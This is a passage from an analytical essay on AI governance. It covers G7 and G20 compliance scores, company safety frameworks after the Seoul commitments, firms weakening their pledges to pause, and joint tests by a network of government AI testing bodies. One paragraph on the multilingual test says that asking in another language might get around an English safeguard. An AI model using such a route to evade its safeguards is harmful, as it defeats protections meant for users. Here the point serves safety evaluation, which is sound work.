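Counting words has limits that a larger sample would not remove. A researcher would count "human control" as a match between British and Chinese texts, although Chinese officials may partly mean political control. Drafters also copy one another. The G20 took its 2019 principles from the OECD's, so finding the same five in both texts is not evidence that the two groups reached them independently. A researcher also cannot tell from word counts which principle a government would give up first.

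### Scores for keeping summit promises

Kirton's stronger evidence is about what governments did after the summits. Analysts in his research groups select some of each summit's commitments and search public sources for what every member did about them. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The groups average these scores and convert the result to a percentage, where −1 is 0 percent, 0 is 50 percent and +1 is 100 percent. If six G7 members comply fully and two partly, the average is 0.75, or 88 percent.

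| Summit | AI commitment that analysts assessed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7, 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| G7, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share research and good practice | 100% |
| G7, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
| G20, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on AI governance | 100% |
| G7, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
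| G7, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The scores are high, but the commitments were easy to keep. The clearest case is the 2023 G20 commitment, on which all 20 members received full marks, including the United States, China and Russia. To comply, a member had to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governance, and verbal affirmation could count as action (Raina and Batra, 2024, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*). Argentina's record included a seminar on web accessibility, a regional conference and its part in a consensus UN resolution.

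The two 2025 scores come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). Both commitments concern adopting AI, which G7 governments had economic reasons to support anyway. The analysts record what governments did but don't estimate what they would have done without the promise, so the scores measure whether governments acted consistently with their promises rather than whether the summit influenced them.

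The choice of commitments probably raises the scores too. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) explains that, when choosing commitments, analysts consider whether members could comply to some degree within a year. This is sensible for an annual report, but it excludes many difficult promises. Kirton's average of 92 percent for AI covers only four of the 57 AI commitments that G7 leaders made from 2018 to 2024. *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a publication for the 2026 summit, gives a lower average of 74 percent for 22 commitments on digital subjects, AI and quantum technology. That is slightly below the G7's overall average of 78 percent, so members may not comply with AI promises any better than with others.

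The method can detect failure. Wu and Kaur gave the United States 27 percent for the 2024 G20 commitments, although none of the 13 they assessed was about AI. In the 2025 G7 assessment, the lowest score was 31 percent, for a promise to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals, while a promise to "promote" investment in quantum technology scored 100 percent. A promise to promote something is easier to meet than a promise to produce a roadmap with agreed criteria, because many actions count as promotion.

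An AI commitment as specific as the roadmap, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, would be a better test. None of the commitments in the table required a government to slow down a company or spend money against its own interests. The scores therefore support Kirton's view that governments usually do what they promise, but not the stronger claim that they share an agenda on AI's dangers.

### What companies did after Seoul

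The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 made a more concrete promise, to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve of the 20 published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around the deadline, names six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices.

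Twelve published frameworks are a real result, although a few companies had started before Seoul. The quality of the frameworks is doubtful. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original 16 signatories in February 2025. None received more than a B-, and six received an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

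*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the 12 frameworks in more detail, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

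These marks are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practices already found across the frameworks would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, which suggests that much of the gap could be closed without new science. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

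Stelling and colleagues judged what the companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no detailed information on safety tests for over a month. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, so both positions were defensible.

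*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on voluntary pledges they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66 percent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on safety. The guidance may have helped them keep their pledges, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and more public attention.

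#### Pledges to pause

The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was to hold back any model they could not make safe enough by their own standards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

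For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which failed, objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

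These are good reasons to treat the grades carefully, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed some commitments weakening without a clear justification. We would expect this pattern if the objection to incompletely theorised agreements is right. Companies could all promise to stop at a dangerous point while that point seemed distant, but the promise became harder to keep as models improved and rivals caught up.

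#### From promise to law

Some of the Seoul promises have become legal duties. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a safety framework, and California's frontier AI law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what would count as a violation is legally unclear. The frameworks now have more force than they did under the Seoul promises, but a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

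### A network of testers

Technical bodies have cooperated more steadily than ministers. In November 2024, ten governments' testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The membership has not changed, even though more countries now have government-backed institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

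After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

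The network has run three joint tests:

1. **One model, several laboratories (2024).** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results.
2. **Safety across languages (2025).** Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of using an AI system to grade the answers.
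3. **AI agents (2025).** Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cybersecurity. The participants were mainly studying how to test agents, which was still a new field, so they did not rank models.

The second test supports the UN Panel's concern that models are less safe in languages with little training data. It was also useful to different kinds of government, because Kenya could learn whether a chatbot was safe in Swahili and Britain could learn whether asking in another language got around an English safeguard.

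The United States was not among the participants in the second and third tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other nine members as participants in the language test, and the same nine took part in the test of agents. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations. The network could evidently work without the United States, though most frontier developers are American.

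The United States then hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026, NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses America's testing body, said the body would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the work as a way to build trust and support confident adoption across borders. The two institutes give different reasons for agreeing on how to test a model, which makes the network the best working example of an incompletely theorised agreement in AI governance.

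The network's members have since gone further. In January 2026 South Korea and Singapore published a test of whether agents could complete ordinary office tasks without leaking data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). In July the network published guidance on automated tests of language models (NAAIMES, *Best Practice*, 2026). The auditors that American companies must hire this month could use such guidance.

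The network's success also depends on how little its members have to do. They don't have to block a model that fails a test, or even ask the company to fix it. A joint finding that a commercially important American model was unsafe would strain the agreement much more than any test so far.

### Whether common evidence changes priorities

Governments that read the same evidence may come to agree on reasons as well as measures. On 23 July 2026, experts discussed that summer's AI summits at a forum Brookings helped organise. They thought views of risk were converging across international meetings, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. Both reports cover disruption to jobs, biosecurity and effects on people's autonomy, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

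This is weak evidence of a change in governments. The forum published an anonymous summary of participants' impressions, without a survey of officials or a comparison with earlier years. The two reports are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio helped lead both. People who agree on a list of risks may still set different priorities, as governments and other groups did in the UN's consultation that spring.

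The same participants expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers were already taking catastrophic risk more seriously. But they noted that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If so, Chinese and Western officials at least classify the dangers in similar ways, which would help them write a common definition of an incident.

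Individual governments seem to respond more to national evidence and direct experience than to shared reports. Burnham made control the top priority nine months after the second International AI Safety Report, following a cyberattack on a British department and a letter from the country's own institute. The United States issued its June order in response to the hacking ability of one American model. The analyst Xiaomeng Lu linked China's greater interest in safety to the progress of its own models.

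The shared reports may have prepared officials to take these events seriously, but nobody has measured that effect. Their influence is easier to see in specific rules. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, which covers loss of control. According to the forum's summary, the incident-reporting provisions of California's SB-53 draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

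California's law is the clearest case in which shared evidence has helped shape a binding duty on frontier developers in the United States, where most of them are based. But it is a state law, and the White House has since asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.
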